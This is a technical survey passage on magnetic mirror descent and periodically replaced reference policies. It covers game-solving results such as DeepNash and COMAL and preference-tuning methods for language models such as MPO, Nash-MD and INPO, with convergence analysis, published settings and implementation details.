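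DeepNash used the same temperature of 0.2 in Stratego. According to its published settings, it replaced the reference every 10,000 learning steps for roughly the first hundred replacements, every 100,000 for the next 65, and every 35,000 after that. The first two phases alone would take about 7.5 million steps, more than the stated maximum of 7.21 million, so the schedule is only a rough guide for reproducing the run. As in the earlier poker experiments, the program blended the old and new references during the first half of each interval.

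Perolat and colleagues took each new reference from a second copy of the network rather than from the learner's latest network. At every step, this copy moved 0.1 percent of the way toward the learner's parameters. DeepNash therefore combined periodic replacement with a running average, which smooths out noise from the last few updates before the policy becomes the reference for many thousands more.

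On Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against expert players in April 2022. It placed third in both the all-time and 2022 rankings. It also won more than 97 percent of its games against earlier Stratego programs. These results show that replacing the reference works at a large scale, but they come from a system with several other components. For example, the team used further training with a probability threshold and a filter during play to remove very bad moves. The trained policy still gave these moves a small probability, so an opponent could prolong the game and wait for one.

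Ataraxos later reached a higher level of play with a fixed magnet whose pull weakened over time. This shows that strong play in a large game doesn't require moving the magnet. It isn't evidence against replacing the magnet, because the two programs differ in so many other ways.

### A magnet that trails behind the policy

Instead of jumping, the magnet can follow the policy continuously. Sokota and colleagues tested the rule

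ρₜ₊₁(y) ∝ ρₜ(y)^(1−r) · πₜ₊₁(y)^r,

which moves the magnet's log probabilities a fraction r of the way toward the policy's at every update. They used α = 1, η = 0.1 and r = 0.05 in Kuhn poker, small Dark Hex, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker. Exploitability fell in all four games, and in some cases apparently much faster than with a falling temperature. It is notable that the same three settings worked everywhere, while the falling-temperature schedules had been chosen separately for each game. The tests used exact payoffs, and Sokota and colleagues left a proof for moving magnets to future work.

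These settings still depend on the size of the payoffs. In the three-response game, where no payoff exceeds 0.4, the linear approximation predicts about 22,000 updates for a thousandfold reduction with α = 1, η = 0.1 and r = 0.05. With α = 0.2, η = 1.25 and r = 0.1, it predicts 390.

*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares the age of the magnet under periodic replacement and under a running average. A magnet replaced every K steps ages from 0 to K − 1 steps and then resets, so its maximum age is twice its average. A running average that moves a fraction r per step has a constant average age of about 1/r. If training fails when the magnet becomes too old, the running average is safer for the same average age.

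Savcı tested this in the Coin Game, a small two-player grid game, with networks trained by PPO. After each run, a newly trained opponent tried to exploit the final policy, and the run counted as a collapse if the opponent made a profit. Each entry in the table covers 40 runs, over four strengths of the pull:

| Running average, r | Collapsed | Replacement interval, K | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
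| 0.01 | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| 0.005 | 25% | 200 | 25% |
| 0.0025 | 50% | 400 | 47% |
| 0.00125 | 75% | 800 | 55% |

The first three rows match the maximum ages, and the collapse rates are almost the same, so collapse seems to depend on the magnet's maximum age and not on whether it jumps. Savcı's headline comparison matches average ages instead. The running average with r = 0.01 had no collapses in 40 runs, while replacement with K = 200 had 10 in 40. Setting K to 100 gives the same protection as the running average. Across all the settings tested, the collapse rate was 25 percent for the running average and 32 percent for replacement, a difference within statistical error.

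At their best settings, the two schedules also produced policies that were equally hard to exploit in the Coin Game, and far harder to exploit than policies trained with a fixed magnet or none. The schedules tied in Connect Four too, but in Othello a trained opponent won 55 percent of games against the running-average policy and 67 percent against the periodic-replacement policy. The evidence for moving the magnet is much stronger than the evidence for any particular way of moving it.

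In Animal Shogi, a small chess-like game, plain self-play produced the policy that was hardest to exploit. A trained opponent won 25 percent of games against it, compared with 43 percent against the running-average version. Its exploitability fell steadily during training, so there was apparently no cycling for a magnet to correct, and the pull only weakened the policy. It is therefore worth trying a short run without a magnet before tuning one.

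In the linear approximation, moving the magnet too late only slows convergence, but in these experiments with neural networks, some runs ended with a badly exploitable policy. Savcı attributes this to the policy changing between replacements, so that the pull toward an outdated magnet eventually outweighs the payoffs. If so, a stronger pull should require more frequent replacement. In Leduc poker, the exploitability of the version with magnet replacement did rise from 0.24 to 2.01 as the pull and the interval between replacements grew. However, slow convergence in a run of limited length would produce the same pattern.

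A running-average magnet can stop the policy from reaching equilibrium. In matrix games, Savcı's update takes an optimistic step and then mixes the result with the average of all past policies. If the average has too much weight, the policy and the average can converge to each other while exploitability is still around 0.1. The largest safe weight falls as the game grows. Savcı proved convergence only from starting points near an interior equilibrium, and conjectured that the update converges from any interior start when the weight is small. In the games where the update stalled, the optimistic step alone reached an exploitability of about 10⁻⁷, so the matrix-game results are not good evidence that the magnet helps.

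### Are there proofs for a moving magnet?

In NashDreamer's appendix, Holeček and Lisý write that they know of no convergence results for magnetic mirror descent with a changing magnet or a falling temperature. By contrast, they describe Regularized Nash Dynamics as provably convergent, which was one of their reasons for preferring it.

The statement is too strong if taken literally. Sokota and colleagues showed that, with squared distance, magnetic mirror descent is the same as mirror descent on the regularized game with a shorter step. Abe and colleagues analyzed a version of adaptively perturbed mirror descent that is this same algorithm with a periodically replaced magnet, so their rates apply to magnetic mirror descent when its magnet is replaced in that way. The rates hold for all two-player zero-sum matrix games, and also for games like Kuhn and Leduc poker if the players update whole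 plans in the sequence form, because the payoff is then linear in each player's plan.

The case is weaker with KL divergence, but two results support it. The outer-loop argument shows that exact solutions approach an interior equilibrium, and the theorem of Sokota and colleagues shows that each inner loop approaches its solution at a linear rate. Neither result gives a rate for the two loops together when every inner loop stops early. Abe and colleagues mention an earlier proof that a modified multiplicative weights method with replaced magnets converges in the limit, but that proof gives no rate either.

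The statement is correct for the form that researchers run in large games, which uses KL divergence and updates each decision point separately. No proof covers that form with a moving magnet, or with a fixed magnet in discrete time. Neural networks and sampled payoffs add further gaps in the theory.

The guarantee for Regularized Nash Dynamics has similar limits. It assumes that each regularized game is solved exactly and that all equilibria are interior, which rules out Kuhn poker. Magnetic mirror descent with a replaced magnet relies on nearly the same argument, and neither method has a proof for the version that uses neural networks. The theory therefore gives little help in choosing between them for a real game.

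### Which equilibrium the magnet selects

Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, and the first magnet then influences which of them training reaches. In a matrix game where some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, the outer-loop identity determines the answer. Every equilibrium policy π⋆ then earns exactly zero against any opponent, so the last term of the identity vanishes. Each replacement reduces KL(π⋆, π) by the same amount for every π⋆. If the policies converge to an equilibrium π∞, adding up the reductions gives

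KL(π⋆, ρ₀) = KL(π⋆, π∞) + KL(π∞, ρ₀),

where ρ₀ is the first magnet. No equilibrium can therefore be closer to the first magnet than π∞ is. If the first magnet is uniform, training selects the equilibrium with the highest entropy.

For example, suppose C in the three-response game comes in two wordings, C₁ and C₂, that raters consider equally good and that do equally well against every other response. Any division of C's 4/7 between them is an equilibrium. If the policy and the magnet start with the same ratio of C₁ to C₂, neither updating the policy nor replacing the magnet changes that ratio, because the two payoffs are always equal. A first magnet that makes C₁ three times as likely as C₂ therefore leads to probabilities of .429 for C₁ and .143 for C₂, even though raters have no preference between them.

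Leal tested whether one can use this effect on purpose. In Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff with a jack at any rate from zero to one third and still play an equilibrium policy. Leal started the magnet at an equilibrium with a requested bluffing rate, then trained with ordinary replacements. Leal also ran the same test in four matrix games. Across the five games, the final policy differed from the requested value by 0.007 on average, and the median combined gain from deviating was 0.00005. A control experiment showed that the result depended on the magnet and not on the policy's starting point.

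In the game where entropy drops most sharply around its highest point, steering was precise over most of the range, but requests in roughly the top quarter produced values that were too low. A request for 0.32 ended near 0.19, at a different equilibrium. In another game, runs with a larger step size ended with very low exploitability but at widely scattered equilibria, so low exploitability alone doesn't confirm that the magnet has selected the intended one. Leal recommends first running several seeds with a uniform magnet in a game where the highest-entropy equilibrium is known.

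Every equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees the same payoff against a perfect opponent, so the choice among them does not affect exploitability. This choice does matter against weaker opponents, who lose more to some equilibrium policies than to others. In a preference game, it also determines which of several equally preferred responses users will see most often.

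## Carrying the method over to language-model training

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) applies magnetic mirror descent to a preference game between language models. It is unrelated to maximum a posteriori policy optimization, an older reinforcement learning method with the same abbreviation. Wang and colleagues kept the three-term objective and the periodically replaced magnet, but they had to approximate almost every quantity in the update because they were working with a language model.

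### From a game to a set of prompts

| In a game | In language-model training |
|---|---|
| Situation in which a player acts | A prompt |
| Action | A response |
| Payoff | A preference model's estimate of the probability that the response beats the opponent's |
| Policy | The language model in training |
| Opponent | A frozen earlier copy of that model |
| First magnet | The model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers |

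Each prompt defines its own preference game. A player with a table of probabilities could solve each game separately, but here one network answers every prompt, so an update on one prompt also changes the answers to others. The magnet is the fine-tuned model rather than the uniform policy common in poker experiments, because a uniform magnet would pull the network toward random, meaningless text.

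The preference model is a language model that reads a prompt with two responses and outputs the probability that one is better than the other. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on public collections of comparisons, by raising the probability it gave to the recorded choice. Unlike a reward model, it can represent cyclic preferences. But this training doesn't force the probabilities for "y beats y′" and "y′ beats y" to add up to one, and if they don't, the game is no longer constant-sum. Averaging the model's outputs over both orders fixes this but requires a second evaluation.

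The equilibrium of this game reflects the preference model's judgments, including its mistakes. RewardBench measures how often a model picks the better of two answers. The smaller of Wang and colleagues' two preference models scored 81.4 percent on its safety questions but 42.3 percent on its difficult chat questions, which is worse than guessing. The larger one scored 90.4 and 66.7 percent.

### What the transfer loses

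MPO estimates each response's payoff from a single opposing response instead of computing it exactly. If the magnet in the three-response game is uniform, response A wins 60 percent of the time against it, counting a tie as half a win. A single comparison, however, gives 0.5, 0.9 or 0.4, depending on the opponent's response. The standard deviation of these values is 0.22, while the win rates of the best and worst responses against this magnet differ by only 0.17. The learner therefore has to average over many comparisons to tell good responses from bad ones. If the judge only named a winner, the standard deviation would rise to 0.49.

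There are also far too many possible responses to list. Llama 3's vocabulary has roughly 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses of 1,024 tokens. A program therefore can't compute the normalizing constant in the closed-form update or search all responses for the one that best exploits the current policy. Most responses will never be sampled during training, so their probabilities change only because the network generalizes from the sampled ones.

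Finally, training can only change a network's parameters in small steps. The objective isn't concave in the parameters, so these steps may not reach the maximum that the magnetic update requires.

### The training loop

One iteration of MPO starts with a batch of prompts and goes as follows:

1. For each prompt, sample a response y₁ from the current policy and a response y₂ from the magnet.
2. Compute the preference model's probability that y₁ is better than y₂.
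3. Subtract a baseline from this probability to get the advantage, an estimate of how much better y₁ did than expected.
4. Take several gradient steps that raise the average advantage minus α KL(π, ρ) minus (1/η) KL(π, πₖ), where πₖ is the policy at the start of iteration k.
5. If the set number of iterations has passed since the last replacement, copy the current policy into the magnet.

Because y₂ comes from the magnet, replacing the magnet in the last step also replaces the opponent. Between replacements, the policy plays against a frozen copy rather than its current self, which affects which convergence theorem applies. The game is symmetric, so Wang and colleagues train only one player, which saves memory.

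### The advantage and its baseline

Wang and colleagues take the baseline from ReMax, which the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes as an extension of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. The program generates one more response with the current policy, always choosing the most probable next token, and uses the score of this greedy response as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline usually makes the gradient less noisy, and it doesn't change the average gradient because the baseline doesn't depend on y₁.

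Suppose the policy in the three-response game is (.395, .290, .315), so A is the greedy response. If y₁ is C and y₂ is A, C scores 0.6. The greedy response scores 0.5 against the same y₂, so the advantage is +0.1. If y₂ is B instead, C scores 0.3 and A scores 0.9, so the advantage is −0.6.

Wang and colleagues chose ReMax because it gives a strong baseline from one additional sample. They list two alternative baselines: the average score of other responses to the same prompt, and the constant 1/2. ReMax doesn't need a critic, the separate network that PPO normally trains to estimate the baseline.

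Implementers need to take care when dividing the reward among tokens. Wang and colleagues define the advantage at token t as

Aₜ = Σ γ^(ℓ−t) R_ℓ − b,

where the sum runs from token t to the end of the response, b is the baseline, and γ is a discount on later rewards. They set the reward R_ℓ at every token to the preference for the whole response. If γ = 1, the first token of a 1,000-token response then collects the preference a thousand times, while the formula subtracts the baseline only once. A long response would earn more than a short one that raters like equally well. The ReMax formula in the survey avoids this by giving every token the score of the whole response once, minus the baseline. This is the safer version to implement.

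The choice matters even more in Wang and colleagues' safety experiments, which used γ = 0.95. If the program gives the reward only at the last token, a token 90 places earlier receives less than 1 percent of it. If it gives the reward at every token and treats the baseline the same way, the advantage is about 20 times larger for all but the last few dozen tokens. Multiplying the payoffs by 20 changes the regularized equilibrium as much as lowering α from 0.2 to 0.01 does.

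### Why one gradient step isn't enough

The gradient steps follow *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (Tomar, Shani and colleagues, 2020), which adapted mirror descent to neural networks for problems with a single learner. Each iteration starts with the policy at πₖ, where the gradient of KL(π, πₖ) is zero. As Tomar and colleagues point out, this penalty would therefore have no effect if the program took only one step per iteration. Just after the magnet is replaced, the policy also equals the magnet, so neither penalty affects the first step.

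The three-response game shows how the number of gradient steps affects how close the policy gets to the exact magnetic update. The policy and magnet start uniform, with α = 0.2, η = 1.25 and exact payoffs, and the parameters are the three logits. With a learning rate of 1, one step covers about a third of the distance to the exact update, four steps cover about 80 percent, and ten cover about 98 percent. With a learning rate of 0.1, four steps cover only 13 percent, and the learning rate limits the policy's movement more than η does.

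Tomar and colleagues found that ten steps worked best across their simulated robot tasks and that one step did clearly worse. Wang and colleagues take four steps. All the steps reuse the same batch of responses, but after the first step the policy being trained is no longer the one that generated them. Tomar and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of an action's current probability to its probability under πₖ, and an MPO implementation should do the same. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode also starts the loop at step 1 instead of step 0, which would leave out one of the four steps.

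### Adding up the KL divergence over tokens

Both penalties compare probability distributions over whole responses, which nobody can list. But a language model does output the full distribution over the next token. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the KL divergence at each position and add the results along the sampled response:

Σₜ KL( π(· | sₜ), ρ(· | sₜ) ),

where sₜ is the prompt followed by the first t − 1 tokens of the response. If the responses come from π, the average of this sum is exactly the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses.

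One can also estimate the KL divergence from only the tokens that the policy sampled, by adding up ln(π/ρ) for each. Suppose that at one position the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the magnet gives each 0.5. The exact KL divergence there is 0.082. The sampled estimate is +0.336 for the more common token and −0.511 for the other, so it is correct on average but much noisier. The exact version takes more memory. For Llama 3, one model's next-token probabilities for a response of 1,024 tokens fill about 260 megabytes at two bytes each.

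Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the sum over tokens in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, calling it the sequential KL divergence. Wang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the sum controls divergence well, but Zeng and colleagues trained on a fixed set of response pairs, and the sequential term in their loss measures the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(ρ, π). On responses that the current policy did not generate, the sum no longer estimates the divergence between whole responses.

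Some training programs average losses over tokens instead of summing them. This is harmless if they average the advantage term too. If they average only the KL term, the KL penalty on a 300-token response is 300 times weaker than the stated α implies. MPO uses the same α at every position, but the strength could also vary. *Se-DPO* (2026), a method for training on fixed pairs, sets a separate strength for each token, so the policy can move farther from the reference at some positions than at others.

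### Two symbols with two meanings

Wang and colleagues use Tₖ for both the number of iterations between magnet replacements and the maximum number of iterations in the step-size schedule, η = 1 − k/Tₖ. These can't be the same number, because k counts iterations from the start of the run. If they were, η would reach zero at the first replacement and then turn negative, and the objective would reward the policy for moving away from πₖ.

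The schedule comes from Tomar and colleagues, who write it as 1 − k/K, where K is the maximum number of iterations. An implementation therefore needs two separate numbers, an interval N for replacing the magnet and a total K for the schedule. With three equal rounds, η starts at 1 in the first round, 2/3 in the second and 1/3 in the third. Restarting the schedule after every replacement would suit the idea that each round solves a new regularized game, but it would be a different algorithm, with much larger nominal steps in the later rounds. Anyone reporting results should state which version they ran.

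The symbol η also has two meanings. In the objective it is the step size, which sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from πₖ, and in the pseudocode's gradient step it is the learning rate. Tomar and colleagues use separate symbols for the two. This is necessary because the schedule starts η at 1, while Wang and colleagues' learning rates are a few millionths or less. A program that used the scheduled η as its learning rate would ruin the model almost immediately.

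### Published settings

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on prompts from two safety datasets called PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-Harmless. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B on a general collection of prompts. The main settings were:

| Setting | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-Harmless | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature α | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gradient steps per iteration | 4 | 4 | 4 |
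| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Discount γ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Rounds of self-play | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The learning rate rises during the first 3 percent of training and then falls along a cosine curve, separately from the schedule for η.

The table of settings omits the replacement interval, but it can be estimated for the general run. Wang and colleagues divided 30,000 prompts evenly among four rounds, and their settings imply batches of 64. If each iteration uses one batch and each round ends with a replacement, the magnet changes about every 117 iterations. The whole run then has about 470 iterations and 1,900 gradient steps.

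With α = 0.3, solving one round's game exactly can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/α), or about 28. Replacing the magnet each round lets these changes multiply, so the limit over four rounds is about 600,000. With α = 0.2, the limit is about 150 for one round and 3.3 million for three. Even a few replacements therefore let the policy change far more than a fixed magnet of the same strength would.

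### Models in memory

Wang and colleagues describe MPO as needing only one additional model, since one frozen network is both magnet and opponent. They don't count the preference model, which also has to run during training. The penalty for moving away from πₖ doesn't require another network if the program saves πₖ's next-token probabilities before the first gradient step.

In the Llama experiment, the policy, the magnet and the preference model each have about 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 48 gigabytes in total. Only the policy needs additional memory for gradients and the optimizer's running statistics. Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

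Generating text also takes time. With ReMax, each prompt needs three responses (y₁, y₂ and the greedy one) and two evaluations by the preference model, so a round of 7,500 prompts requires generating 22,500 responses.

### MPO-RT: moving the penalty into the reward

Wang and colleagues also tested a variant called MPO-RT, for "reward transformation". It removes the magnet term from the objective and subtracts the penalty from the reward instead:

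reward = P(y₁ beats y₂) − α ln( π(y₁) / ρ(y₁) ).

The penalty for diverging from πₖ stays in the objective. Neither this version nor MPO's sets a limit on the divergence, although Wang and colleagues call this one a hard constraint and MPO's a soft one.

"Magnetic Preference Optimization" describes its two algorithms, MPO and MPO-RT, as theoretically equivalent, citing the result that magnetic mirror descent is ordinary mirror descent on an adjusted payoff with a shorter step. The equivalence holds if the policy is a table of probabilities for whole responses, but not if a program computes MPO's KL term token by token and treats the sampled text as fixed, as Tomar and colleagues' gradient treats the situations its learner visits. In that case, only MPO-RT penalizes early tokens for later departures from the magnet. Magnetic mirror descent and Regularized Nash Dynamics differ in the same way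 in games with several decisions.

In a simple example, each response has two tokens, and the first is *a* or *b*, each with probability 0.5 under the magnet. Responses that begin with *b* win half the time. Responses that begin with *a* win if the second token is *g*, which has probability 0.1 under the magnet, and lose otherwise. With α = 0.2, both MPO and MPO-RT settle on choosing *g* after *a* 94 percent of the time. For the first token, MPO compares win rates of 0.94 and 0.50 and chooses *a* 90 percent of the time. MPO-RT also subtracts 0.39 from the value of *a* because *g* is unlikely under the magnet. This lowers the value to 0.55, so MPO-RT chooses *a* only 56 percent of the time.

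MPO-RT also has noisier rewards, because the penalty depends on the log ratio of a single sampled response. If a response is 10 nats more probable under the policy than under the magnet, the penalty at α = 0.2 is 2, twice the full range of the preference score. Wang and colleagues lowered α to 0.02 for MPO-RT because the penalty acts directly on the reward. Lowering this temperature tenfold changes the regularized equilibrium, so MPO-RT's weaker results can't be attributed to the placement of the penalty alone.

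## Recognizing the same pull in other preference-tuning methods

Many preference-tuning methods have a reference policy somewhere in their formulas, but it doesn't always act as a magnet. One way to find out is to write the method's exact update as a product of powers:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^a · ρ(y)^b · exp( c qₜ(y) ),

where qₜ(y) is the win rate of response y against the opponent, minus one half. In the magnetic update, a = 1/(1+αη), b = αη/(1+αη) and c = η/(1+αη). Dividing these gives

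α = b/c and η = c/a,

so the three exponents reveal the temperature and the step size, whatever letters a paper uses.

If b is zero, there is no magnet. A "reference" that the method resets to the current policy before every update doesn't count as a magnet.

A second test looks at where training can stop. If a + b = 1 and the policy no longer changes, then for any two responses to the same prompt

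ln( π(y)/π(y′) ) − ln( ρ(y)/ρ(y′) ) = ( q(y) − q(y′) ) / α.

In the three-response game with a uniform magnet and α = 0.2, the limit is (.441, .206, .354). The log ratio of A's probability to B's is 0.76, which matches the difference in their payoffs, 0.153, divided by α. Horwitz and colleagues write this equality in terms of logits and describe it as the common target of several methods, including Nash-MD and MPO. For MPO, it can describe the target only while the magnet is fixed.

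The condition describes the regularized equilibrium only if q is measured against the policy itself, so we also need to check which opponent a method uses. Identity preference optimization (IPO), in its original form, trains on fixed data against a fixed opponent. With the uniform policy as both magnet and opponent and α = 0.2, its exact solution in the example is (.513, .223, .264), the best regularized reply to uniform play. This solution has an exploitability of .063, compared with .047 for the regularized equilibrium.

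### Nash-MD plays against a mixture

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD as a way to solve the regularized preference game. It first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference,

mₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−αη′) · ρ(y)^(αη′),

then takes a mirror descent step from this mixture, using payoffs against it:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) exp( η′ q(y; mₜ) ).

With η′ = η/(1+αη), the exponents on πₜ and ρ match those of the magnetic update. Munos and colleagues make the same comparison with mirror descent on the regularized game. That method uses the same penalty, KL(π, mₜ), but measures payoffs against πₜ.

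Changing the opponent makes little difference at first. In the three-response game with α = 0.2 and η′ = 1, both methods make the same first update because the policy and the magnet both start uniform. After the second update, their probabilities differ by about .001. But Nash-MD with a constant step eventually settles at (.456, .204, .340) instead of the regularized equilibrium, because it always computes payoffs against an opponent closer to the magnet than the policy is.

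The convergence theorem for Nash-MD allows for this error:

KL(π_α, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − αη′) KL(π_α, πₜ) + 2η′².

The last term disappears only if the step size shrinks. With η′ = 2/(α(t+2)), the divergence after T updates is at most 8/(α²(T+1)). At α = 0.2, this bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.001 after about 200,000 updates. For the magnetic update, starting from the uniform policy, the theorem of Sokota and colleagues guarantees this after 17. Both results assume exact payoffs.

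For language models, Munos and colleagues let the mixture weight vary from 0 (self-play) to 1 (always playing the reference). They trained models to summarize text and used a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. Every version kept a KL penalty toward the same supervised model, the magnet, so only the opponent varied. The policy trained with a weight of 0.125 won 59.2 percent of comparisons with the self-play policy and 83.7 percent with the policy trained only against the reference. A weight of 0.25 gave only 50.4 percent against self-play, so the results didn't change smoothly with the weight. Munos and colleagues didn't tune the methods individually and presented the results as an illustration.

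The mixture also has its own intractable normalizing constant, so the implementation has to sample from an approximation.

### Iterative Nash Policy Optimization is the magnetic update

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid this difficulty by playing against the current policy. The method, INPO for short, has an update with two parameters, τ and an inverse step size that the paper calls η. Writing λ for the inverse step to avoid a clash, the update is

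πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−τ/λ) · ρ(y)^(τ/λ) · exp( P(y beats πₜ)/λ ).

Using the win rate instead of the win rate minus one half only multiplies every response by the same constant. The exponents are therefore a = 1 − τ/λ, b = τ/λ and c = 1/λ, which give

α = b/c = τ and η = c/a = 1/(λ − τ).

Since 1 + αη = λ/(λ − τ), the shortened step η/(1+αη) equals 1/λ. INPO's exact update is the magnetic update with a fixed magnet, written in terms of this shortened step.

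This equivalence gives INPO a stronger convergence guarantee than the one in the INPO paper. There, Zhang and colleagues assume bounded log ratios between policies and prove that the last policy's divergence from the regularized equilibrium falls as 1/T when the step size shrinks. By the theorem of Sokota and colleagues, the same update converges linearly with a constant step size η, if η is at most 4α.

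The published settings are far from that limit. Zhang and colleagues used λ = 0.005 and τ = λ/3, which correspond to α = 0.0017 and η = 300. The largest step size covered by the guarantee at this temperature is 0.0067, about 45,000 times smaller than theirs. If two responses differed by 10 percentage points in win rate, an exact update would multiply the odds between them by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The experiment made only three updates, and a network trained for a limited time may not get close to the exact solution of any of them. The linear rate therefore explains little about that run.

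### A loss that needs no normalizing constant

INPO reaches the update by regression on pairs of responses. The normalizing constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the ratio of two probabilities. Define

h(y, y′) = ln( π(y)/π(y′) ) − (τ/λ) ln( ρ(y)/ρ(y′) ) − (1 − τ/λ) ln( πₜ(y)/πₜ(y′) ).

The exact update is the policy π for which h(y, y′) = ( q(y) − q(y′) )/λ for every pair of responses. Minimizing the squared error in this equation would require the average win rate of each response, which takes many comparisons to estimate.

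Zhang and colleagues replace this target with the result of one comparison. They draw two responses from πₜ, ask the preference model for a winner y_w and a loser y_l, and minimize

( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2λ) )².

On average, this loss differs from the original only by a constant that doesn't depend on π. This is because y′ is both the other response in the pair and a random draw from the opponent, so comparing y with it gives an unbiased estimate of y's win rate.

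The first update of the three-response game illustrates this with λ = 1 and τ = 0.2, which correspond to α = 0.2 and η = 1.25. Everything starts uniform, so h is just the log ratio of the new probabilities, and each comparison has a target of 0.5 in favor of the winner. A beats B 90 percent of the time, so the average target for ln(A/B) is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. The average targets for ln(B/C) and ln(C/A) are 0.2 and 0.1. No policy can satisfy all three, because these log ratios must sum to zero. The least-squares fit gives each response the average of its targets against A, B and C, counting zero against itself. These averages are 0.1, −0.067 and −0.033, which equal the payoffs against uniform play. The regression therefore gives the same policy as the magnetic update, (.367, .311, .322).

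The argument requires two independent draws from the current policy. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead sampled eight responses to each prompt, ran a small tournament of 11 comparisons, and trained on the best and worst responses. This selection probably gives a clearer training signal, but the chosen pair is no longer representative of the policy's responses, so the magnetic update no longer exactly minimizes the loss.

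Zhang and colleagues also removed the magnet by setting τ to zero. With a preference model as judge during training, this lowered the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 42.6 to 41.6 percent, and on Arena-Hard from 37.8 to 36.5 percent. The policy starts at the magnet, so the first of the three updates has the same target with or without it. The magnet therefore affects the target in only two updates, too few to show whether it prevents cycling.

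### COMAL replaces the reference

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) adds an outer loop around INPO. Like MPO, it periodically replaces the magnet, but between replacements its policy plays against its current self.

Liu and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to a Nash equilibrium if some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. Their proof also allows the inner loops to stop early, as long as the error at the t-th replacement falls as 1/t⁴. Since the inner loop converges linearly, its length only has to grow in proportion to ln t. The result covers a moving magnet with KL divergence in a preference game, but doesn't include a convergence rate for the whole run.

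The theorem's constants make it a poor guide for choosing settings. In the three-response game with α = 0.2 and η = 1.25, it requires about 350 updates before the first replacement, while the linear approximation gave a best interval of 13 updates. The required number also grows with the number of possible responses and with the inverse of the smallest equilibrium probability, so it is far too large to be practical for whole responses from a language model.

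In COMAL's own test game, which also has three responses, b beats a and c beats b with probability 0.9, and a beats c with probability 0.8. The equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Starting from (.2, .5, .3), iterative versions of IPO and of direct preference optimization (DPO), another method that trains directly on response pairs, cycled. INPO converged to a point away from the equilibrium, as expected with a fixed magnet. COMAL reached the equilibrium with 200 inner loops of 25 updates each. At these settings, 25 updates don't come close to solving an inner game, but in the linear approximation each loop still removes about an eighth of the remaining error.

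Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 42 iterations, using about 10,000 prompts in each. They compared COMAL with INPO at two regularization settings, λ = 0.002 and λ = 0.01, and with iterative IPO, which has no separate magnet. The same 8-billion-parameter preference model guided training and judged the results. COMAL's win rates, in percent, were:

| Opponent | Best checkpoints | Last checkpoints |
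|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| DPO | 70.6 | 67.8 |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9 | 54.5 |
| INPO, λ = 0.01 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| INPO, λ = 0.002 | 51.3 | 56.8 |

The test set is AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. That is too large to distinguish the best COMAL checkpoint from the best INPO checkpoint with λ = 0.002. The last checkpoints differ by much more than sampling error. INPO started getting worse after five passes through the prompts, while COMAL kept improving until the sixth.

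The new magnet may not have caused this difference. COMAL followed the same path as INPO with λ = 0.002 for the first 12 iterations, then replaced the reference and raised λ to 0.01 to stabilize training. The change in λ alone makes each step five times shorter. The INPO run with λ = 0.01 doesn't separate the two effects, because it used that value from the start. A proper control would have raised λ after 12 iterations and kept the old reference.

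### Adding exploration to the same update

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), from Nan and colleagues, keeps INPO's target and fixed magnet but changes which responses the learner trains on. It is designed to address the game in which INPO, sampling only from its own policy, may need a number of samples exponential in 1/α.

Each round starts by comparing responses from earlier policies and a separate explorer policy. The learner fits the magnetic update to these comparisons, with an added term that keeps the new policy close to the previous one by raising the likelihood of the learner's own recent responses. The method then chooses the next explorer by looking for responses on which the new policy could still disagree strongly with some other policy that fits the data so far.

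Nan and colleagues prove that total regret over T rounds, measured with the best policy found so far, grows roughly as √T and does not depend exponentially on 1/α. The bound does depend on how hard the set of policies is to explore. The proof requires this set to be finite and to contain the equilibrium. Except very near equilibrium, the set must also contain the target of each magnetic update. The result applies to the best policy or an average of the policies, not the last one.

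The proof also requires the number of comparisons in round t to grow as t³, so 100 rounds need about 26 million in total. A second version, BENPO, lowers the growth of regret to log T, but it assumes procedures that solve a game and search all responses exactly.

For language models, Nan and colleagues replaced the search for an explorer with a cheaper approximation and called the result DENPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations at four settings, with three runs of each. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o mini as judge, where the untrained model scored 34.8 percent:

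| λ | α | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 53.7 | 52.0 |
| 0.00375 | 0.0025 | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| 0.001875 | 0.00125 | 46.3 | 57.6 |
| 0.0009375 | 0.000625 | 30.2 | 58.3 |

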